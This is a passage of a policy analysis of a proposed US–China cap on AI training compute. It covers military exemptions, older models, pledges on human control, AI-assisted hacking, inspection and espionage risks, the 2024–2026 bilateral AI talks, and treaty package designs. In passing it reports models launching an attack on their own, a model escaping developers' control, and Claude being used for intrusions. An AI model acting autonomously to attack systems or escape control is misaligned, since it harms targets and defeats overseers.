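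The drone figure is roughly the computation needed to train ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015, on 1.3 million pictures. One H100 running at half speed could do this training in under two hours. A network that took a hundred times as much computation to train would still be well below the reporting threshold.

The allowance for older models is also generous. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word). An army could therefore train an old 100-billion-parameter model on about 17 billion tokens of its own documents, or more than 100,000 books' worth, before it reached 10^22 FLOP. To go further, it would have to give the agreement's staff access to all its training code and data. Either country's armed forces seem very unlikely to do that with classified material, so 10^22 FLOP might be the practical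 limit for a military that obeyed the rules.

Running models is harder to reconcile with the draft than the table suggests. A warship or mobile headquarters with more than sixteen H100s would count as a site that inspectors must be able to visit. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every such site from an international airport within 12 hours, but no navy could guarantee that for a ship at sea. Navies would presumably demand an exception or keep their onboard computers small enough not to count.

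The cap would mainly restrain the next generation of large general models. Armed forces increasingly get such models from companies. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes a growing military reliance on commercial cloud computing and models, which blurs the line between civilian and military systems. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is one sign of this reliance. According to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), the Pentagon banned Anthropic's model, Claude, after the company insisted on guarantees about how the military would use it.

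### Why a military exemption would defeat the cap

Governments usually exempt their armed forces from rules on AI. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The nuclear inspection system has a similar gap. Countries without nuclear weapons may, under their standard agreements with the IAEA, withdraw uranium from inspection for a military use other than explosives, such as a submarine reactor. No country has yet done so, but Australia's plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines has made the gap a practical problem for the agency.

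An exemption from a training cap would be much worse, because a submarine reactor uses up its fuel, while a model is a file that its owner can copy. If an army could lawfully train a model with 10^27 FLOP, it could pass the file to a company or use the model to generate training data for smaller civilian models. Inspectors would have no way to tell where a company's sudden improvement had come from. An exemption would also leave uncapped the systems that a rival most fears, and a model that escaped its developers' control would be no safer if it belonged to an army.

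Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that public debate has focused on AI's hypothetical help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and has neglected the surveillance and targeting for which armed forces already use AI. They worry that personal data in commercial models could help adversaries, and think armed forces may need to insulate their systems from such models. An army that did this might want to train its own large models, which would give it a stronger reason to ask for an exemption from the cap.

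*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes limiting compute only for military AI, the reverse of an exemption, with several countries checking one another. That would avoid the objection that a general cap holds back useful civilian work. It might also fit the danger better if compute predicts risk more closely in military systems than in others, which the paper offers only as a hypothesis. However, a company could train a civilian model of any size and then sell it to the armed forces. To close that gap, inspectors would have to monitor the models that armed forces run as well as those they train.

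### Old models under a lower limit

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Without a cap, China could therefore expect to match today's best American model in about that time, although American models would have improved by then.

A cap changes this, because the older American model keeps running while China is no longer allowed to train one as large. Suppose the United States trained its best model with 10^27 FLOP before the agreement. A new model under the limit can match it only once better algorithms make up for the missing compute. The table uses the lowest and highest rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett reports.

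| Limit on new training runs | Time to match the old model if efficiency triples each year | Time if it rises sixtyfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4.2 years | 13 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | 6.3 years | 20 months |

So each tenfold cut would make an existing lead last longer, at either rate. This is the closest parallel to Russia's complaint about precision weapons, since in both cases something outside the limit gains value as the limit falls. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would make the lead last even longer. China could narrow the gap by adapting its own older models, but the draft limits that too.

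The parallel with Russia is imperfect because warhead limits did not restrain American cruise missiles, whereas a training cap would stop both the American and Chinese armies from getting much larger models. A Chinese general might reasonably prefer a small permanent disadvantage to an open race against a country with seven times as much compute. The cap would also help preserve China's lead over every country with worse models.

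Negotiators would find it difficult to remove the advantage. The United States could promise to delete its largest older models, but nobody could prove that it had kept no copies. It could also accept limits on running them, but Scher and colleagues concede that controls on inference would be more invasive than controls on training. Inspectors would have to learn what military computers were doing, perhaps during a crisis.

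An army can train small models for drones under any plausible limit, and a lower cap on large training runs doesn't make a given drone more dangerous. If a government demanded limits on armed drones in return for a compute cut, the linkage would therefore be mostly tactical, even if the government sincerely feared drones.

### The pledges on human control

China and the United States have twice agreed that people should control certain military decisions. Joe Biden and Xi announced the first agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024. Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, which Bessent described on television the next day.

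| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What people must control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Major military actions, or in one of Bessent's versions any military decision that AI makes |
| American source | A written White House summary | Bessent's interview |
| Chinese summary | Repeats the point about nuclear weapons | Has Xi urging that AI always remain under human control, with no military pledge |
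| Legal force | A political statement | A political understanding |
| Verification | None announced | None announced |

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records their agreement that people must keep control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons". It also says they stressed developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", but this wording creates no specific commitments. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* noted that the official Chinese summary echoed the nuclear statement.

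The Lima pledge covers only the final decision to order a nuclear strike. AI could still analyse radar data, warn of an attack, propose targets or steer a missile, and a president who had six minutes to decide might depend heavily on its warning. Both governments probably gave up little by making the pledge, because neither is likely to have wanted a machine to order a strike. In a memorandum a month earlier, the United States had already ruled out using AI to get around its launch procedures. But China had resisted making such a commitment in public, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, so its agreement was a small diplomatic change.

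The Shenzhen understanding covers far more activity, but in much vaguer words. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later he spoke only of launching a major operation. A drone that picks its own target might break the broadest of these promises and still comply with the narrowest.

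"Involved" is also a weak word, because it covers an officer who approves 100 computer-selected targets in an hour, with 36 seconds for each. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. In the Chinese version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi makes a general appeal for the two countries to guard against AI's risks. Beijing may have accepted everything Bessent described, but nothing in its own summary would require it to admit that.

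Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" over AI and that the rivalry would not affect it. He is probably right that they are separate, because a rule that a person must approve an attack does not limit how good the computer's advice is or how much compute produced it. Both countries could keep the rule with or without a cap, so they have no substantive reason to tie it to one. But because the rule does not limit capabilities, it also does little to reassure a state that fears the other side's older or more numerous models.

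### Hacking and defence under a cap

Frontier models are now very good at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them, and they were already fairly good in 2025. That August DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest in which AI systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the work, though only a few of the break-ins succeeded. China denied involvement. In his November 2026 interview Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

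Cyber attackers and defenders both have to find flaws before they can exploit or repair them. A training cap that keeps better models from attackers therefore also keeps them from defenders.

Suppose a widely used program has 100 flaws, and the best model that the cap permits can find 80 of them. If defenders run that model first and repair everything it finds, an attacker with the same model finds nothing. But if state A also has an older, larger model, it might find the same 80 and 15 more. If state B has no such model and cannot train one under the cap, A can use those 15 flaws for years. Without a cap, B might find and repair them within months.

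In practice defenders need much longer than this, because hospitals and power companies often keep running old software after a fix is available. Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI can attack important systems that nobody has yet secured. A cap that took effect in that period would keep attackers from getting stronger models while defenders caught up with the models attackers already had. It would work less well if defenders needed a stronger model than the attackers' to catch up, and it would not stop criminals from using models already published.

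Compute also matters after training, because a state can find more software flaws by running more copies of a model for longer. If the United States kept seven or eight times as much hardware as China, it could search far more software, for attack or defence. Hacking ability is therefore substantively linked to a cap in much the same way as military AI, but the effect on security is harder to predict.

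Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against Chinese models. He did not present this as an objection to a cap, but another American official easily could. The argument would be stronger against giving up old models or hardware than against limiting new training, since a training cap would leave the present American lead in place and might prolong it.

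### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

Washington and Beijing made their best-known bargain over hacking in 2015. American officials had complained for years that the Chinese military hacked companies to steal designs and business plans. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with doing so. In April 2015 Barack Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of foreigners who stole trade secrets by hacking. At the end of August, a few weeks before Xi Jinping's planned state visit to Washington, the Washington Post reported that officials were preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to negotiate.

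On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations and to hold regular talks between ministers, but the agreement was a political commitment without inspections.

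The agreement restricted hacking by purpose rather than by method. A government could still break into a foreign ministry, or even an aircraft manufacturer to get plans for its air force to use, as long as it did not pass them to its own manufacturers. Earlier that year the United States had discovered the theft of personnel records on more than 21 million people, which it blamed on China. The agreement would not have forbidden that theft, and American intelligence agencies did not want a rule that would have restricted their own work.

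Commercial intrusions did fall. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by 72 groups it believed were Chinese had dropped by about 90% in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The charges against the officers may have started it. Xi was also reorganising the military and fighting corruption, which would have made it riskier for officers to hack companies for private profit. Some of the work seems to have moved to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were harder to detect, so the actual fall may have been smaller than FireEye reported.

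The sanctions threat cannot explain why the decline began, because that happened before Obama signed the order. It better explains the steepest drop, which FireEye recorded in the summer of 2015. It also best explains the pledge, because Beijing had previously refused to distinguish commercial espionage from other kinds and accepted the distinction within weeks of the threat. The most likely explanation is that Xi was already bringing the hackers under tighter control for his own reasons, which made it easier for Obama to get the pledge from him.

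The restraint did not last. In March 2018 the US trade representative reported that Chinese hacking of companies was continuing. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well outside the agreement. In December prosecutors charged two men with hacking dozens of companies and linked them to the Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations. By then the Trump administration had imposed broad tariffs, for hacking among many other reasons. Obama's threat had given China a reason not to steal, and that reason weakened once penalties were in place anyway.

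### Inspectors as spies

Verification is a second link between hacking and a cap, because it could expose sensitive information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes cameras in data centres, inspections to look for hidden ones, and a method borrowed from the IAEA in which inspectors compare a building with its plans. Data centres commonly have security cameras already, but their owners do not normally share the footage with a foreign government. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors from both countries would have to approve the larger permitted training runs in person. They could not take data or storage devices out of the building, but Scher and colleagues still list leaks of sensitive information among the agreement's costs.

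Governments have worried for decades that inspections would expose their secrets, sometimes correctly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that Soviet objections to inspectors held up arms control until the 1970s, when the two sides agreed to rely on satellites and other remote methods. It also says that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared exposing trade secrets. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

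Inspections could expose more at a data centre than at a missile base. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but a spy who copies a model's parameters has the model. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte. A monitoring device that secretly sent out a megabyte a second could copy them in about 12 days. If engineers physically limited the device to a kilobyte a second, copying them would take about 32 years. That limit would protect the model but not smaller secrets, such as a new training method, and the device could also bring in malicious software.

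More reliable checks tend to reveal more about the work being inspected. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could repeat part of a declared computation to confirm that it happened as stated, or classify the work from coarse measurements of the chips. Repeating a computation is more convincing but requires access to the code and data. Classification needs less access and would probably be easier to fool.

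China has already shown this kind of suspicion. When its regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20 in 2025, they cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. A device that reports a chip's position to a treaty inspector would look much the same to those regulators. Americans would have similar fears about Chinese inspectors in OpenAI's or Google's data centres. The 2025 paper on four institutions lists concern about Chinese espionage as one of three things that could wreck cooperation, along with general hostility and Chinese objections to the chip export controls.

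Either government might therefore ask for a promise on hacking before it let inspectors in. The obvious model is the 2015 agreement, with a rule that neither side may use inspections for any purpose except checking the cap. But rules about purposes are weak, since the same photograph of a server room can help both an inspector and a hacker. The promise would also conflict with the draft's other methods. Scher and colleagues include cyber capabilities, along with satellites and signals intelligence, among the "national technical means" that countries may use to check on each other. A state that promised not to hack data centres would give up one of its better ways to find a secret data centre.

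The link is still substantive, because a state that expects to lose its best models through inspections has good reason to reject a cap it would otherwise accept. Engineers could reduce the problem with devices that both countries build and test together, but this would take years.

### What either government has asked for

No government appears to have made limits on military AI or hacking a condition of a compute cap, which is unsurprising while no cap is on offer. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither side's summary of the May 2026 Beijing summit explicitly mentioned technology competition, although the leaders touched on AI and cyber issues. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global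 AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, so he was unlikely to say what he would want in return for accepting more of it.

If negotiations began, China would have the better case for bringing up American military models, because it is behind and a lower cap could keep it behind for longer. The United States would be more likely to bring up hacking, as it did in 2015. The objection that inspectors could spy would probably arise before both, because a government has to decide whether to admit inspectors before it can accept even a high first cap. The advantage of older models becomes serious only as the cap falls.

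## US–China AI talks, 2024–2026: what each side tied to them

The United States and China have never negotiated over a compute cap, but their official talks about AI are the closest available test of whether they would make AI safety depend on other disputes. China has often broken off talks with Washington over Taiwan, but it did not break off the AI talks in November 2026, when the United States tightened its chip controls.

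### What China suspended over Taiwan

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. On 5 August China's foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, cross-border crime, criminal investigations and the return of illegal migrants. Most of the channels took well over a year to reopen.

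| Channel | Time until talks resumed | How they resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | 3 months | Biden and Xi agreed in Bali, November 2022 |
| Defence policy | 17 months | Biden and Xi agreed in California, November 2023 |
| Drugs | 18 months | The same summit, with an American concession |
| Safety at sea between the two navies | 20 months | The same summit |
| Calls between regional commanders | 25 months | The same summit |

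China suspended the drug talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and resumed them in return for a US concession on a different subject. Washington announced no concession on Taiwan. Its only visible concession came in the week of the California summit, when it took a Chinese police laboratory off the export blacklist and China resumed cooperation against fentanyl. The laboratory had been on the list since 2020 over the treatment of Uyghurs.

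Washington wanted most of these talks more than Beijing did, so China could suspend them and lose little. It did not suspend trade. China had also halted military exchanges in 2008 and 2010 because of arms sales to Taiwan, and resumed them within about a year each time.

Nuclear talks followed a similar course. In November 2023 American and Chinese officials held their first arms control consultations in nearly five years. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry said it would not discuss another round, because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. It said Washington had to respect China's core interests and create the necessary conditions for dialogue. State Department spokesman Matthew Miller replied that China was following Russia's lead in refusing arms control while other disputes remained.

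The comparison is only partly fair. Missile defences affect how useful a Russian warhead is, but an air defence battery in Taiwan doesn't change how many Chinese missiles could reach the United States. Arms sales might affect the chance of a war in which either side used nuclear weapons, but the link between the sales and the talks was mostly tactical. China may also have welcomed a reason to stop the talks, since American officials had complained that it never answered their November 2023 proposals. The two governments appear not to have held another round since, and the three-way declaration in Shenzhen set no date for one.

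China does not always react this way. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved about $11 billion of arms for Taiwan, one of the largest packages ever. China sanctioned 20 American defence companies but kept to the trade truce and received Trump in Beijing five months later.

### From Geneva to Beijing

Biden and Xi also agreed in California to hold talks on AI. American and Chinese officials met in private in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The same day, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors and electric cars. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office.

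Xi still agreed to the Lima pledge on nuclear decisions that November, four months after suspending the nuclear talks. The dispute over Taiwan evidently did not rule out every agreement about nuclear weapons. But the pledge, a single sentence in a summit summary, was easy to accept because it committed neither side to meet again.

Trump and Xi revived the AI talks in Beijing in May 2026. The clearest official record is an answer that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave to a question on 19 May. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo said the two leaders had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue about it, but he gave no date, agenda or list of participants. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the governments had still announced few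 details in July.

The two governments also described the summit differently. Liu writes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". By September the wording had changed to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The addition of "respect" may matter because Beijing had used the language of respect in July 2024 when it demanded an end to arms sales to Taiwan.

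Responsibility for AI had meanwhile moved to the trade negotiators. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai contrasted this with the Geneva talks, which diplomats had led. It said the trade teams had the steadiest working relationship, and predicted that the new dialogue would lean towards trade matters such as export controls.

Some Americans who wanted the talks gave reasons that were unlikely to reassure Beijing. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy there, told an audience in July that dialogue shows Washington what China is doing in AI and where it is vulnerable. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Trump's administration wanted an AI summit because it feared that China was gaining the advantage.

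### The conditions of August 2026

On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published terms for the talks. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that the account often signals official thinking. The account called on the United States to prove, before any "substantive" discussions, that American AI companies had to follow the same safety, disclosure and audit rules as, presumably, their Chinese competitors. It also wanted the participants to work together to draw a clear distinction between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition".

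The second demand would have required a much larger concession from Washington than the first. The United States decides for itself which chips threaten its security. If it had to agree with China on a definition of such threats, Beijing could object to any export control as disguised competition. The post also accused Anthropic of bad behaviour. In 2025 the company had blocked Chinese-controlled firms from its services on national security grounds, the kind of decision China could have challenged under a joint definition.

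Because these conditions appeared in a social media post, Beijing could treat them as policy if Washington responded, or ignore them if it did not. Russia's conditions on missile defence were far more binding, since successive presidents repeated them and the parliament wrote them into its resolution on New START.

### The September dialogue and the incident channel

The talks opened three weeks later, on 20 September, at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. The US had still not adopted the new safety and audit rules that the first condition called for. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier, and his trade negotiator. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Greer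 said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject China had most consistently wanted to reopen.

Washington therefore had its own condition, that the AI talks leave out chips, and China took part anyway. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry describing the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The same negotiators dealt with tariffs and the trade truce during that round, so the AI talks were separate from chip controls but not from trade.

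After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange would take place by November, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both points. The ministry also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

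Neither government has explained which incidents would call for a message. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. An American-Soviet agreement of September 1971 was much more specific. It required each country to notify the other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to announce in advance any missile launch beyond its own territory in the other's direction. The two countries signed it eight months before they agreed to their first limits on missiles.

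A channel also helps only if both sides use it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though China had kept that line open when it cancelled other talks over Pelosi's visit.

American officials stressed how little they had agreed to. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). On the day he met Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi, who seemed more open to setting boundaries.

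Outside the talks, Beijing continued to object to export controls. Xie Feng, its ambassador in Washington, said in a *Newsweek* interview that the two countries should install "guardrails and brakes", but also that "technological decoupling" was a recipe for risk. According to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), his example was the startup Hugging Face, which used a Chinese open model to stop an attack that OpenAI models launched on their own in July. Xie was in effect claiming a substantive link between technology restrictions and safety. His example supports the narrower point that defenders benefit from access to good models, but it doesn't show that selling China more chips would make anyone safer.

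### Whether the November exchange took place

In early October, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* listed three subjects for the November round. It quoted a person close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been very short in September, so the two countries would take up specific problems in November. They might first agree on what counts as a major risk. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a country that failed to report. Finally, China wanted to take a full part in the discussion of AI and wanted more countries to be heard.

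The American plans only partly overlapped with this. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He did not mention deadlines or penalties.

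Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that he and Xi had not discussed how to define them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In Xinhua's summary, Xi called for more communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The most specific result on AI was the pledge on military decisions that Bessent announced.

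Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December. In September Bessent had said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks, Phoenix TV reported. Bessent and He Lifeng both went to the summit, so they could easily have talked there. But in a 24 November essay for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed subjects for the next stage without describing any new round. The essay's photo caption still listed the dialogue as due that month.

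By contrast, Ng reports that China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. If the AI dialogue had produced answers to the October list, the governments would probably have announced those too. They may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, as Yonhap had interpreted the September wording. The governments have published neither a definition of a major risk nor reporting rules.

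### What each side asked for and what it accepted

| Demand | Who made it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The same safety, disclosure and audit rules for American companies | China, through Yuyuan Tantian | Talks began without them |
| A jointly drawn line between security and competition | China, through Yuyuan Tantian | No announced definition, and a new American chip rule |
| Changes to chip export controls | China | Excluded from the September talks |
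| Alerts about serious AI incidents | United States | A channel with no published rules |
| Deadlines and consequences for failing to report | China, through Yuyuan Tantian | None announced |
| No move towards global governance | United States | No new institution or binding rules |

The United States got more of what it asked for than China did, partly because it asked for less. It got the channel and the exchange of views it wanted without giving up any of its controls on chips. China got recognition as the other leading AI power and a place in a regular dialogue. These may have mattered a good deal to Beijing, but none of its published conditions were met.

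Keeping subjects apart therefore favors one side. The country ahead in chips gains when negotiators leave chips out, just as the United States gained when the New START negotiators concentrated on offensive arms. China had reason to press for a link between chips and the AI talks, but it chose not to insist on one.

Taiwan remained an underlying issue throughout. According to Xinhua's official summary of the September summit, Xi welcomed further dialogue on AI, then asked Trump to handle Taiwan carefully to lay a solid foundation for cooperation. In Shenzhen, Xi said the United States should do the right thing on Taiwan to avoid major disruption to the relationship. He did not threaten the AI talks in particular, but China's actions in 2022 and 2024 had probably made an explicit threat unnecessary.

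### Separable, or merely cheap

The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented computing three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China threatened countermeasures, but the two leaders still discussed AI at the summit. On 24 November, according to a Caixin headline, the United States added several more companies in Southeast Asia to its export blacklist, including one linked to Alibaba. An optimist could conclude that both governments can keep a dispute over chips from damaging a discussion of safety.

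A sceptic would answer that the AI talks survived because neither side had anything to lose by continuing them. No company had to stop a training run, and no inspector visited a data centre. The US–Russian record supports this view, since the two countries' hotlines and launch notifications still worked in 2026, months after their last limit on warheads had expired. A working US–China incident channel would similarly be poor evidence that the US and China could agree to deep cuts in compute.

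The sceptic still has to explain why China stayed in the AI talks, since it left the 2024 arms control talks, which had just as little at stake. Such talks are easy to suspend, because a government can show anger without hurting itself. That China stayed in November is some evidence that it regarded a chip rule as less serious than arms for Taiwan, or that it valued the AI talks more than the nuclear ones.

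The percentages in this example are invented. Suppose an observer gives equal odds to two readings: that the subjects are separable, and that China would link them once the stakes were high. The AI talks had perhaps a 90% chance of surviving the chip rule on the first reading and, because the stakes were low, perhaps a 70% chance on the second. Their survival should then raise the observer's confidence in separability from 50% to only 56%. Now suppose talks on a lower cap would have an 80% chance of surviving a similar shock on the first reading and 20% on the second. Starting again from 50%, the observer's confidence should rise to 80% if those talks survived and fall to 20% if they broke down. With any similar figures, the outcome of talks on a lower cap would be stronger evidence than the survival of the AI talks.

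The trade truce is probably a better explanation than either of these. Both leaders wanted it to last. Trump needed China to buy from American farmers after his party's losses in the midterm elections, and Xi was hosting a summit meant to show that China could manage the relationship. The two governments had assigned AI to the same negotiators who maintained the truce, so walking out of the AI talks would have annoyed people Beijing needed in the tariff talks. If so, the link to trade protected the AI talks for as long as both sides wanted the trade deal.

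That protection could become a weakness in January, when the truce is due to expire. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi will probably have to settle its future at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapsed and the AI dialogue continued, that would be much stronger evidence than anything in Shenzhen that the two sides can keep AI separate from other disputes. An American arms sale to Taiwan, especially a large one, would be another good test, because Taiwan is the dispute over which China has suspended talks.

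### What a negotiation over limits would show

Reporting rules would give each government a little more to lose. A government that had to report an escaped model within a day might have to reveal a security failure at one of its leading companies, and perhaps what the model could do. Yuyuan Tantian's idea of consequences for failing to report would make accepting such a rule riskier still. An American refusal would be weak evidence that Washington was tying AI to other disputes, since it also objects to international regulation on principle. But if both governments accepted such a rule and then obeyed it during a quarrel over chips, they would have shown that they can keep an AI commitment separate from other disputes, which two summits could not show.

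Negotiations over a compute cap would reveal why China wants relief from chip export controls. Under a low common ceiling on hardware, China would have little use for more imported chips. If Beijing dropped its demand for relief as the proposed ceiling fell, that would show it had wanted the chips for use. If it asked for the same relief at every ceiling, it would probably be using the cap as leverage. The current talks can't distinguish these motives because they don't involve a ceiling.

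Greer could keep chips off the agenda in September because Washington wanted only an alert system, which China was willing to provide without asking for anything in return. In negotiations over compute cuts, an American president who wanted China to stop a training run would have to decide whether that was worth easing some chip restrictions. Nobody outside the administration yet knows what the decision would be, and the administration may not know either.

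A cap would also change how China could respond to disputes over Taiwan. Suspending a dialogue would only cancel the next meeting, but if China sent inspectors home from its data centres, the United States would probably do the same, and each would have to guess whether the other was still keeping to the limit. Russia did something similar under New START. In August 2022 it refused to let inspections resume after a pause during the pandemic. Putin suspended Russia's participation the following February, but Russia still promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. Because a cap would also restrain the United States, China might be more cautious about suspending it, or might find the threat to do so more useful.

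## Package designs for a compute cap

Negotiators can decide how much of a compute agreement would be damaged by a dispute between Washington and Beijing over Taiwan or chips, even though they can't prevent the dispute. Governments have used all six designs in the table for other purposes, but never for compute.

| Design | How it would work | Demand it answers | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
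| Stand-alone cap | The treaty limits training, and other forums handle chips, Taiwan and hacking | A quick agreement without concessions on other issues | The side that is behind refuses the next cut |
| Preamble | The text says chip access and training limits are related, but limits only training | Recognition that negotiators can show at home | Each side later interprets the words its own way |
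| Counting rule | Whatever could replace the capped item uses up part of the same allowance | Fear of substitutes | Inspectors cannot count the most important substitutes |
| Companion agreements | A cap and an export agreement take effect on the same day | Fear that the other side will take its gains and stop | One legislature blocks both |
| Staged exchange | Each verified cut brings some export relief | Doubt that the other side will deliver | A crisis or a new government stops it halfway |
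| Reserved withdrawal and reviews | Cuts start now, but a stated event lets a party leave, and the parties meet on fixed dates | Fear of what the other side may do later | The event is too vague, or a party leaves too fast for others to react |

### Separate forums and preambles

A stand-alone cap suits a high first limit, because China would give up little to meet it. The next cut would require China to give up more, while export controls would still be handled in another forum, where Washington would have no need to make concessions. An American government that wanted the second cut would probably have to offer some concession on the controls, so the two issues would be largely linked in practice.

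A sentence in the preamble would be an even smaller concession. Modeled on New START's, it might say that training limits and access to chips are interrelated, and that this will matter more as the limits fall. Chinese negotiators could show the sentence to their leaders, while American negotiators could tell Congress that it bound nobody. That might be enough if Beijing mainly wanted recognition, but not if it wanted more chips for inference. Beijing could also cite the sentence later as proof that Washington had agreed to discuss chips before any further cut.

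### Counting rules and companion agreements

New START counted conventional warheads on strategic missiles as if they were nuclear. A compute cap could treat older models in a similar way. For example, each country might be allowed hardware equal to a million H100s, with a chip counting as two if it runs a model trained above the current limit. If the United States used 200,000 chips for such models, they would count as 400,000, leaving 600,000 for everything else. It could keep its old models, but it could run only 800,000 chips in total, a fifth fewer than without them. The cap could also count rented chips against the tenant's country, so a Chinese company's cluster in Malaysia would count toward China's allowance.

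China would then get some compensation for the American lead, and no state would have to prove it had deleted a file. But inspectors would need to know which model each chip was running, even at military sites. No counting rule could cover rare earths or arms sales to Taiwan, because they can't be measured in the same units as compute.

Companion agreements on the compute cap and export relief would each take effect only if the other did. They would appeal to a government that expected its rival to accept the cap and then not grant export relief. The Duma tried this in 2000, when it made START II's entry into force conditional on American ratification of agreements on missile defence, and the treaty never took effect. The export agreement would not need the Senate's approval, but the next president could undo it while the cap still bound China.

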